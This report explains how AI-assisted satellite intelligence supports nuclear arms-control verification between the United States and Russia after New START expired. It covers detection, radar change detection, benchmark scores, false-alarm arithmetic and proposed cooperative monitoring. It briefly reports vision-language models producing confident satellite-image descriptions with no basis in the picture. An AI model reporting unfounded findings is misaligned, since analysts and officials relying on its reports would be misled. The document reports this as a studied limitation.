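# How AI-Enabled Intelligence Affects Verification and Confidence-Building between Nuclear-Armed Rivals

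## How nuclear rivals check on each other, and where AI enters

Verification, in nuclear arms control, means judging from evidence whether a state is keeping an agreement about its nuclear weapons. Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, relied on it from 1972 until February 2026, when the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces expired. Most of the evidence has always come from intelligence that each state gathers with its own satellites, radars and listening stations. Machine-learning systems now help analyse this intelligence by detecting, classifying and counting objects, and by combining or summarising reports. AI-enabled intelligence is intelligence produced with the help of these systems. It has arrived at a time when American and Russian inspectors no longer visit each other's bases.

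Four terms recur in this field, and people often use them loosely. Monitoring is collecting evidence, as when a US satellite photographs a Russian missile base. Verification is judging what that evidence shows, for instance whether the launchers at that base and elsewhere stay under an agreed ceiling. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that reduces the fear of attack without necessarily limiting any weapons, as when Russia tells the United States a day ahead that it will test a missile. Reassurance means convincing a rival that one does not intend, or is not able, to do what it fears. A government attempts this when it leaves its bombers unarmed and in the open during a crisis, where the other side's satellites can photograph them.

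The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* places a stage of analysis between monitoring and verification, in which specialists sort the data, test its reliability and compare sources. Then comes evaluation, which the guide calls "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Treaty language can be unclear and evidence is always incomplete, so political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond to them. This standard doesn't require certainty, and small violations could go unnoticed.

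### From satellites to inspectors

For much of the early Cold War, talks on limiting nuclear weapons stalled over inspection. The United States wanted it, but the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. Reconnaissance satellites, which the United States first flew successfully in 1960, offered a way round the dispute. The Department of State's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. On 26 May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) resulted in two agreements: the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

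Both agreements relied on national technical means (NTM), a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Article V of the Interim Agreement (*1972 SALT I*, 1972) legally bound each side to use its NTM in keeping with international law and not to interfere with the other's while they were checking the agreement. A further clause banned deliberate concealment. The ABM Treaty contained the same promises, and according to the State Department's analysis of that treaty, a Standing Consultative Commission would take up questions about how the two sides carried it out.

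As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, satellites did this checking without any human presence on the ground. Because the two sides relied on satellites, they limited launchers rather than warheads. A missile silo is a large concrete structure that takes many months to build, and a submarine's launch tubes are visible in port, but no satellite could photograph the warheads inside a missile's nose.

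The follow-on treaty, SALT II, showed that intelligence could help sustain an agreement with no legal force. The two leaders signed it in 1979, but the US Senate refused to ratify it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Both governments still said they would respect its main limits. They broadly did so until the United States abandoned the limits in 1986, though it had complained of Soviet violations. They could do this because NTM do not depend on a treaty. The Congressional Research Service notes that each country would run its satellites and radars anyway for general intelligence, whereas on-site inspections take place only under a treaty.

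The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of US and Soviet ground-launched missiles. A ban on missiles is harder to check by satellite than a limit on silos, because missiles can be stored indoors. One banned Soviet missile also had a first stage much like that of a permitted intercontinental missile. The treaty therefore introduced on-site inspection, in which each side's inspectors visited the other's declared facilities. American inspectors lived outside the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk.

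The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspection to long-range forces. Warheads were still counted indirectly, by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. The treaty also gave each side access to the other's telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. According to a 1991 State Department summary, it banned any practice that denied full access to this data. The summary appears in *New START*, a critique in which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, judged the next treaty by that older standard.

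### New START

That next treaty was New START, which the two presidents signed in April 2010 and which entered into force on 5 February 2011. Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and a combined total of 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could fill quickly.

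The warheads actually on each missile counted toward New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and the parties declared that number for inspectors to check. Each bomber counted as one warhead by convention, although the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the maximum load at 16 to 20. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage.

The checks worked because they supported one another, as the tracking of a single Russian missile shows. Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk, and again when it reached its destination, so American analysts knew where and when to point a satellite. The missile bore a unique identifier, and a shared database recorded the numbers, types and locations of such weapons. Once the missile was on a launcher, American inspectors could pick it at short notice for a warhead count. The Russians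 could cover the warheads to hide their design, but inspectors still had to be able to see how many there were. Satellites could follow the missile from plant to base but could not count its warheads.

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17 in the first eleven months, and the two exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. They also shared telemetry from up to five missile tests a year on each side. A Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year, dealt with disputes.

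Two articles of the treaty matter especially for intelligence. Article X repeated the SALT promises not to interfere with the other side's NTM or use concealment that impedes them, though it exempted ordinary cover at ICBM bases. Article VIII was a confidence-building measure. It required a party that expected its actions to look ambiguous, such as raising the readiness of its missiles, to take steps to prevent misunderstanding, which could include explaining those actions in advance.

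### How the system ended

The United States and Russia halted inspections and the commission's meetings when the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020. The United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the US nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. In February 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits but stopped supplying data and notifications. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

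For its last three years the treaty therefore had limits but almost no cooperative checking, and US findings grew vaguer. The State Department reported that it had detected no large Russian build-up, but that without inspections the United States could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. In its report for 2024, the department judged that Russia was "probably close" to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of it. The Federation of American Scientists stresses that this assessment came from NTM alone and cites it as a sign of how capable those means can be. It is also a sign of their limits, since counting the warheads on missiles chosen by inspectors would have given firmer evidence of whether Russia had exceeded the limit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*, Michael Elliott, who represented the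 chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, expects intelligence estimates to widen from a narrow figure to a range of possibilities, and military commanders to ask for more weapons to cover the range.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had used its only permitted extension in 2021. Its expiry ended the three numerical limits, the right to inspect, the database and its notifications, the telemetry exchange, the duty to head off misunderstandings and the consultative commission. It also ended the legal ban on interfering with national technical means (NTM) and on hiding strategic weapons from them. No older treaty on strategic forces remained in force as a fallback, because the United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, as Wired-Gov's *New START Expiry* (2026) records. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty has its own non-interference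 clause, but it protects only the monitoring of underground nuclear tests.

While the ban held, each side had some reason to think that the other was leaving its warning systems alone. Its loss does not mean that anyone has begun to blind satellites, but a government might now misread a fault or a disturbance. As CFR notes, analysts who find that an early-warning satellite has gone blind could suspect that an attack is under way. They also have no standing commission in which to ask about it.

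The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement, which was separate from New START and did not expire with it. Each gives at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. In August 2026, when 41 states called on others to give such warnings, the Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the appeal did not concern Russia, which already exchanges notifications with the United States. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported the reply in *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). These notices make it less likely that a test will look like an attack, but they do not include the number of weapons either side has.

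Nothing has replaced the limits themselves. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them informally for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Washington never formally answered and that President Donald Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. When asked about a quiet understanding to do so, the US official Christopher Yeaw told an audience in Washington, "I know of no such agreement", RFE/RL reported.

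On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) finds no steps in their joint statement to limit arsenals or manage nuclear risks. The leaders also set no timetable, according to the Reuters account in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A week before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the three powers were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026).

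The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting might become a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with Washington alone or in a three-way format. The state news agency RIA Novosti reported his remarks in *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, also says no negotiations are under way in any format in its editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Washington's wish to include China is one of several obstacles. Because inspectors are unlikely to return soon, some researchers have turned to ways of monitoring without them. For now, each side relies on its own sensors.

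### What the sensors record

Optical satellites take photographs in visible light. Their resolution, the size of the smallest detail they can separate, is at best about 1.22 × λ × h / D, where λ is the wavelength of the light, h is the satellite's height and D is the diameter of its mirror. A one-metre mirror at 500 kilometres can therefore resolve about 30 centimetres, and a 2.4-metre mirror about 13 centimetres. At 30-centimetre resolution, a 20-metre mobile missile launcher is about 65 pixels long, enough to tell it from most lorries. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, and they photograph only surfaces, so they cannot show what is under a roof or inside a nose cone at any resolution.

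Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works in darkness and bad weather. The satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, and microwaves a few centimetres long pass through cloud almost unhindered. But waves that long spread out, so a three-metre antenna sending three-centimetre waves from 500 kilometres up illuminates a patch of ground about five kilometres wide, which is far too coarse to pick out a vehicle. SAR therefore collects echoes while the satellite travels several kilometres and processes them together, as if they had come from one antenna of that length. This improves the detail to a metre or two, and to less if the radar dwells longer on its target. The images are grainy, colourless and hard for an untrained person to interpret, but metal objects stand out brightly. By comparing images from two passes, analysts can sometimes find tracks where vehicles have disturbed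 the soil.

Infrared sensors detect heat. Early-warning satellites use them to spot the exhaust of a rising missile, and finer instruments can show that a building is in use or an engine has been running. Signals intelligence, the interception of radio traffic, radar emissions and telemetry, can reveal activity under a roof unless the other side encrypts its messages or keeps silent.

Water blocks light and radar within a short distance, so navies search for missile submarines mainly with acoustic sensors. These are underwater microphones on ships, submarines or the seabed that pick up the sounds of machinery and propellers.

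How often a sensor observes a site can matter as much as how much detail it captures. Revisit time is the interval between successive observations of the same place. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, but the Earth turns beneath it, so a single satellite may get a useful view of a given base only once a day or less. That is ample for monitoring a silo, which doesn't move, but a mobile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 120 kilometres away after three hours. Shorter revisit times require more satellites, which produce more images than analysts can examine by eye.

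### From sensor to judgement

That surplus is the main reason for bringing in AI. In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, whose first task was to use software to label vehicles and people in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Nuclear monitoring has moved in the same direction. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) describes research spending at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. Data science's share of the agency's programme for remote sensing and related techniques grew by about half between 2017 and 2020, while the agency's budgets for arms control technology were flat or falling. The largest item in its 2020 budget for monitoring, detection and verification, about $170 million of $543 million, paid for satellite sensors that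 detect nuclear explosions.

Turning sensor data into a judgement about compliance takes five steps. The table shows these steps for a base that houses mobile missiles. Governments keep their systems secret, so the last column reflects only what is publicly known.

| Step | What happens | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Someone decides which sites to observe, with which sensor and when | People set the priorities; software plans the satellite passes and can redirect a second satellite after an alert |
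| Detecting | The launchers in each image get a label and a count | **AI**, with analysts checking the results |
| Comparing | Today's image goes beside earlier ones, and two launchers turn out to be missing | **AI** flags the change; analysts look for the reason |
| Combining | Radar images, intercepted signals and any declared data join the photographs | **AI in part**: software matches records and drafts summaries; analysts settle conflicts between sources |
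| Assessing | The government decides whether the activity breaks an agreement or signals an attack | People, increasingly with machine-written summaries in front of them |

The first four steps are monitoring and analysis, and only the last is verification in the strict sense. The boundary is less firm than the table suggests, because the earlier steps affect what evidence is available for the last. An official who receives a summary instead of the images depends on what the software included and left out, and an alert that sends a satellite to one base takes it away from another. Still, the last step requires a judgment that better detection does not supply. American officials had to decide whether a possible excess of a few warheads for part of 2024 was serious enough to act on, and no count of missiles, by software or by people, could have settled that.

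## What machine analysis can and cannot detect

Software can find large military objects in satellite images and detect changes at a known site, across far more imagery than people can examine. *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a seminar announcement from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, put the area that commercial high-resolution satellites photographed each day at millions of square kilometres, of which one analyst could review about 100. Software is much less reliable when an object is rare or unlike anything in its training data, which is a serious weakness in a search for treaty violations.

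### From image to finding

A government may want to know each day how many launchers are at a mobile-missile base. Long before that day's image arrives, people go through old images, draw a box around every launcher and note its type. They also collect negative examples, such as fuel tankers and long lorries that look a bit like launchers. Pierson writes in *Sensing the Threat* that negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the US government.

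A neural network then trains on the labelled images. It outputs boxes and types, and a program measures how far these are from the human labels and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many thousands of rounds, the network can take an unlabelled image and return a list of boxes, each with a type and a score between 0 and 1.

Someone has to set the threshold score above which the system reports a detection. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the real launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. The detection rate (or recall) is the share of real launchers that the system finds, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. A developer can improve either rate by moving the threshold, but this makes the other worse, so a single figure for "accuracy" means little.

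The next step is change detection. Software lines up the new image with older ones, so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground, and compares what it finds with a baseline, a record built up over months of what is normal at that base. If nine launchers usually stand outside and today there are seven, the system raises an alert. A good baseline will include routine departures, such as two launchers leaving every Tuesday for training, so that these don't trigger alerts.

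An alert can also direct another sensor to the site, a step analysts call cueing. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) describes how this might work at a bomber base. A radar satellite would watch the base in all weathers while an algorithm counted the aircraft and sorted them by type. Once the clouds cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical camera to identify individual bombers. The paper illustrates the radar step with images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which software has labelled aeroplanes and helicopters. It gives no figure for how often the labels were right.

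Finally, an analyst compares the alert with older images and reports from other sources, then accepts or rejects it. Pierson wants machines to scan images first by default, and complains that US agencies still do most of this scanning by hand even though the technology is mature. Scanning by machine first would save a great deal of labour. Analysts who saw only the alerts could still reject false ones, but they would not catch a launcher the software missed, because they would never open that image.

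### Reading disturbed ground from radar

An object detector cannot find a launcher that has already driven away, but coherent change detection using synthetic aperture radar (SAR) may still reveal its tracks.

A radar satellite records the amplitude and phase of every echo. Amplitude is the echo's strength, which makes up the ordinary radar picture. Phase is the point in its cycle that the wave has reached when it returns. Phase depends on how far the wave has travelled, so it is sensitive to very small movements on the ground. If the wave is three centimetres long and a stone moves one millimetre away from the satellite, the round trip grows by two millimetres and the phase shifts by 24 degrees.

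One pixel of a gravel road contains thousands of stones, and its phase is the combined effect of all their echoes. The value looks random, but it will be nearly the same on the next pass if the stones have not moved and the satellite follows almost the same path. Software aligns the two images very precisely and calculates their coherence, γ, over a small window of neighbouring pixels:

γ = |Σ s₁s₂*| / √(Σ|s₁|² × Σ|s₂|²)

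Here s₁ and s₂ are complex numbers that hold the amplitude and phase of the same pixel on the first and second pass, and the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase. If the ground is undisturbed, the terms in the upper sum point the same way and add up, so γ is close to 1. A heavy vehicle that churns the gravel between passes makes the terms point in random directions and largely cancel, so γ falls towards 0. Analysts usually display high coherence as white and low coherence as black, so a vehicle's route appears as a dark line.

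Morić and Korda show such lines across fields near a military base at Yelnya, Russia, using radar passes a few days apart before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) sets an ordinary photograph of a facility beside its coherence map. The photograph shows a road leading in, and the map shows that something, possibly construction work or heavy vehicles, disturbed the road between two dates. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, already uses long series of radar phase images to look for undeclared activity between observations.

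This arithmetic does not require AI. Interpreting the result is harder, because rain, melting snow, ploughing and wind in the trees also lower coherence, and a map of a large site can be full of dark patches. A trained classifier can separate long, narrow tracks from shapeless blotches and compare the tracks with the usual traffic. Morić and Korda propose algorithms of this kind to alert analysts to unusual movement around warhead stores, but they publish no detection or false alarm rate. Tracks stand out clearly on compacted sand, which keeps its coherence well when undisturbed, but much less clearly on a forest floor.

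Even with a perfect map of the tracks, an analyst cannot identify the vehicle, or count the lorries if several used the same road. The map shows only that the movement happened between two imaging passes. Tracks outside a warhead store could come from a transfer of weapons or a delivery of roofing materials.

### How well the systems perform

Governments rarely publish scores for their own systems, so most of the evidence comes from academics working with commercial images. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger public tests, built by a team that includes several researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology. The team collected 10,738 images of military sites in 24 countries and used them to test 43 vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about an image. The best average score across all tasks was 71%. The table shows how scores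 varied by task.

| Task | Best model | Average of all 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what changed between images | 94% | 68% |
| Name the specific type of facility | 88% | 54% |
| Say whether a given object is present | 87% | 50% |
| Work out what a facility is for | 67% | 29% |
| Count objects | 64% | 41% |
| Mark where a described object is | 50% | 5% |

The models were better at recognising types of sites than at counting the objects there or marking their positions. This is a problem for arms control because limits on launchers and bombers depend on counts. Most questions offered four possible answers, so random guessing would get about a quarter of them right.

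OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest at marking the position of objects, but Lai and colleagues had used the same model to write the descriptions for that task, which may have helped it. None of the models had special training on the images, and AI companies have released stronger models since the test ended in May 2026, so a current model trained on military data would probably do better.

Specialised training can greatly improve detection. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) trained a small vision-language model to recognise surface-to-air missile sites, using only 101 images of such sites and 200 civilian scenes. It described 164 of 203 other missile-site images (81%) as military. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, did so for 32%. The test was deliberately hard, using mostly images that another large model had failed to recognise.

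The trained model also mistook two of 100 civilian images for military ones, a false alarm rate of 2%. Köksal and Alatan report this as "98% precision", but precision normally means the share of alarms that are real. Some of the model's errors came from circular fields and industrial plants that resembled launch pads, while vegetation and camouflage hid real sites.

There seems to be no comparable public score from 2025 or 2026 for silos, military aircraft or heat signatures. Silos are probably the easiest of these to detect. Morić and Korda note that a silo for the American Minuteman missile is about 24 metres deep and that digging it produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Silos also look fairly similar from country to country, and a detector that misses a construction site one week has another chance the next. Loading a missile into a finished silo is quicker. A Sandia National Laboratories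 study from 2000 estimated that it takes about 12 hours for a large Russian missile, so a satellite that passes once a day could miss it.

The best-known public work on thermal imagery is an experiment that Stanford HAI described in 2024. Analysts and students compared ordinary photographs with images from HotSat-1, a commercial thermal satellite launched in 2023, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again. People made that judgement, and Stanford HAI acknowledged that no automatic method could yet determine whether a site was making weapons.

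There is even less public evidence on fielded systems. Project Maven, the US military's image-labelling programme, has grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps to select targets. The usual figures for its detection accuracy date from 2024, when Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reported that soldiers in one US Army corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and much less often in snow. The software has changed since then, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released newer figures. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. Targeting also depends on human decisions and other intelligence, so this finding does not establish how well the software recognises objects.

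### What language models and agents add

An older detector can find only the types of object on a fixed list. A vision-language model accepts open questions, such as whether a compound has a double fence and a covered loading area, and can explain its answer. It can also combine an image with text, which helps an analyst who has a photograph, an intercepted message and a two-year-old report about the same base.

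A model's answer can depend heavily on how the question is phrased. When Köksal and Alatan asked a large model to explain an image, it recognised 101 of their 318 pictures of missile sites as military. When they asked it a yes-or-no question, it recognised 245. They did not report how many civilian scenes it would have called military if asked the same way, so some of the gain may reflect a greater tendency to answer yes. An analyst who already suspects a site will tend to ask the leading yes-or-no question.

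Fluent wording is a further problem, because a well-written paragraph takes more effort to check against the image than a box drawn in the wrong place. *SenseBench* (2026) tested how well 29 vision-language models could describe defects in satellite images, and found that they often produced confident reports with no basis in the picture.

*VLRS-Bench* (2026) found that current models also struggled to reason about how a landscape would develop, and that models trained specially on satellite imagery often beat larger general ones. This is consistent with the 94% for identifying changes in the test by Lai and colleagues, because seeing that a new building has appeared is much easier than working out what the builders will do next.

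An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with software tools. After an alert at a missile base, it could search the archive for earlier images, run a detector on them, request a radar pass and draft a report for the analyst. This could cut hours from an investigation, but an early mistake may affect every later step. If the agent mistakes a lorry for a launcher, it may search for more launchers and interpret the next image on that assumption. Nobody seems to have published a test of such an agent on nuclear forces.

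Vision-language models may also help developers find the conditions in which an image classifier repeatedly fails. Smoke, bad weather and camouflage are common causes of these failures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether a method for finding them also works on military images, which are of lower quality than civilian ones and cover fewer environments.

### Why violations are hard cases

A system that looks for nuclear violations has almost no examples comparable to the vast numbers of ships that a ship detector can learn from, because known violations are few and differ from one another. Some violations also have no distinctive appearance. Under New START, a 701st deployed missile would have looked like the other 700. To detect it, an analyst would have needed an accurate count of the whole force, and a system that missed 2% of the missiles would have undercounted by about 14.

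Training data is scarce even for ordinary military equipment. Lai and colleagues point out that most of the relevant imagery belongs to companies or is only partly open, and that expert labelling is expensive. The most similar earlier dataset had 300 labelled images. Köksal and Alatan started from a list of air-defence sites that satellite enthusiasts had compiled, and obtained 318 usable images of 129 sites.

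Public radar data has different gaps. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) describes the standard collections. One widely used set covers ten types of military vehicle, imaged by radar from a small aircraft. Another contains 16,463 images of aircraft in seven classes. Six are airliners, such as the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A330, and the seventh is "other", which covers everything else. A program could score very well on this second set without having to recognise a bomber.

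Intelligence agencies hold far more imagery, but Pierson describes it as scattered across organisations and levels of secrecy, so developers often can't get the images they need to retrain a model. Models also go out of date as a rival modifies its equipment. Simulated images can fill some gaps, and one of the public radar datasets combines real and simulated images of vehicles. But a simulation can include only what its makers already know about the rival's equipment.

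Detection is harder when countries build the same kind of facility differently. When China built new missile silos, it covered many of the construction sites with inflatable domes like those over tennis courts. People identified the domes with the help of a state television clip. A detector trained on American and Soviet silos would have had no examples of these domes. Facilities that make nuclear material or warheads vary even more than silos do, and their owners often disguise what goes on inside.

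An ordinary classifier handles unfamiliar objects badly because it can choose only from the types it was trained on. It may label a new type of launcher as a familiar one or classify it as background. Either error can come with a high score, because the score reflects how closely the object fits the learned types and is not a reliable probability that the label is correct.

Developers without examples of violations can train a system on normal activity alone and have it flag anything unusual. This approach, called anomaly detection, could in principle catch a kind of cheating that nobody has seen before. It would also flag harmless events, such as a burst water main, a general's visit or the first heavy snow of winter. And if a state was already cheating when the training data was collected, the cheating becomes part of what counts as normal.

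### What a small error rate does over a year

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a government photographs 400 sites once a day, producing 146,000 images a year, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of images that show no violation and catches 95% of real violations. If two violations occur in the year, each visible in one image, the detector will raise about 1,460 false alarms and, on average, 1.9 true ones.

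The chance that any given alarm is real follows from Bayes' rule:

P(violation | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of images that show a violation, which in this case is 2 in 146,000. About 0.13% of alarms, or one in 770, are correct. This happens even when the detector works properly, because so few images show a violation that false alarms on 1% of the rest far outnumber the correct alarms.

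A small team could check the roughly four alarms a day that the 400 sites produce. The danger comes when a government treats an alarm as a finding, or when a crisis leaves no time to check it properly.

An independent second check removes most false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates examines every alarm, it will wrongly confirm only 1% of the false ones, leaving about 15, and will keep 1.8 of the true ones. About one in nine of the remaining alarms is then real. But this calculation assumes that whatever caused the first detector's error doesn't affect the second. That is unlikely if both examine the same photograph, because a shadow that resembles a launcher could trigger a false alarm in both. The detectors may also have been trained on the same small public datasets and so have the same blind spots.

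The next table shows how quickly the benefit disappears. The first column gives the chance that the second check repeats the first check's false alarm. True alarms stay at about 1.8 in every row.

| Chance of repeating the error | False alarms left per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 15 | 1 in 9 |
| 10% | 146 | 1 in 82 |
| 50% | 730 | 1 in 405 |

Missed violations overlap in the same way. If a launcher is under a roof, neither detector will find it, however many times they process the image. A check that uses a different kind of evidence helps much more. Shadows in a photograph do not affect radar, and intercepted radio messages do not depend on the weather. Even these checks are not fully independent, since a large crane could look suspicious in both a photograph and a radar image, and a rival could try to disguise its activity from both.

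Error rates this low are also difficult to measure. Köksal and Alatan saw two false alarms in 100 civilian images, which is consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 7%. Over 146,000 images, that could mean 350 false alarms or 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would have to run the system on about 3,000 innocent images without a false alarm. That is feasible, but the images would have to resemble those from the sites the government monitors. The detection rate is harder to measure. To show with the same confidence that a system catches at least 95% of violations, it would have to catch 59 out of 59, and no one has that many confirmed examples of one kind of nuclear violation.

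Human review is not an independent check on software if the reviewer relies on the same outdated information. This may have happened in the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in that campaign. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that its databases did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). AI's role is disputed.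 The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and the article notes that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, which reviewers with outdated information had little reason to look for. Other press accounts also blame over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

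## Monitoring by satellite with the inspected state's help

In November 2025, Igor Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists proposed remote monitoring that the monitored state actively helps, which they call cooperative technical means (CTM). For example, a state could open the roof over a launcher so that a satellite can see it. When a rival relies only on national technical means (NTM), the monitored state just has to leave the rival's satellites alone and not hide what the rival is looking for. Under CTM, it would also open a silo or uncover a missile's warheads while a satellite passed overhead, or paint a code on a bomber.

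Parts of this approach are old. Under START, the 1991 treaty, either side could ask the other to display its mobile missile launchers. Crews then opened the garage roofs and left the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them, according to Glaser and Niemeyer's *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (2021). Under New START, a state that scrapped a bomber had to cut up the fuselage and leave it in the open for at least 60 days. These displays supplemented inspections, but Morić and Korda want displays to replace inspections until Russia and the United States are willing to admit inspectors again.

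In the first stage of the proposed agreement, the two governments would recommit to New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and promise again not to interfere with each other's NTM. The displays would begin in the second stage, with a joint commission to settle disputes. An informal arrangement would be enough. It would not need ratification, and other countries could join later. Each side could use commercial images as well as its own, which would let it publish evidence of a violation without revealing how much its spy satellites can see.

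Cooperation also changes what AI is needed for. An analyst who knows which silo will open, and when, has only one image to read. AI is more useful between displays, when analysts have to watch hundreds of sites for unannounced activity.

### What each side would display

The inspecting side would choose a missile silo and name a time, and the host would open the door. The inspecting side would then check whether there was a missile inside, because New START set a lower limit for launchers with missiles than for all launchers. Commercial photographs at 30-centimetre resolution already show the interiors of open silos, but Morić and Korda concede that nobody knows whether such images can reliably show that a silo is loaded. They think images at about 10 centimetres could, in good weather. At least one government has satellites that sharp. In 2019 President Trump posted a secret photograph of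 a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts worked out that a US satellite had taken it at roughly that resolution.

Commercial satellite cameras are improving. By July 2026, Korda wrote, several companies could take images at 25 centimetres or better. Some also sell images sharpened by software to what they describe as the equivalent of 15 centimetres, though sharpening cannot reliably recover detail that the camera didn't record. The host could make monitoring easier by painting the missile's nose cover a distinctive colour, lighting the shaft or putting radar reflectors in empty silos. It could also cheat with an inflatable dummy or with a cover that made a loaded silo look empty. The cover would be more serious because it would hide a weapon.

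Submarines are large enough to count in port with cameras or radar. A state that keeps them in an underground base would have to announce each departure and show the submarine on the surface first. The crew would open the hatches in port to show whether the launch tubes held missiles. In one photograph with 30-centimetre resolution, Morić and Korda can see five bumps inside the open tubes but cannot tell whether they are missile canisters or watertight seals, so at that resolution an analyst can count the submarines and their tubes but not the missiles.

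Bombers are simpler to monitor because New START counts each nuclear-capable one as a single warhead, so nobody has to see what it carries. After radar and AI had counted the aircraft at a base, an optical satellite would identify individual planes. Some distinguishing features are too small to identify this way. A nuclear-capable B-52 has a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of its fuselage, which the conventional version lacks, but at 30-centimetre resolution that fin is only one pixel long. Morić and Korda therefore suggest painting a code on the wings or fuselage. A legible letter needs to be roughly seven pixels high, or about two metres at that resolution, and a bomber has room for that. Analysts would look up the code in a shared database to find the aircraft's type and declared base.

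Codes would make cheating riskier, because a single bomber without a valid code would reveal a violation even if analysts didn't have a complete count. But painted codes are easy to copy, and if two bombers carried the same one, analysts could detect the fraud only if satellites photographed both at about the same time.

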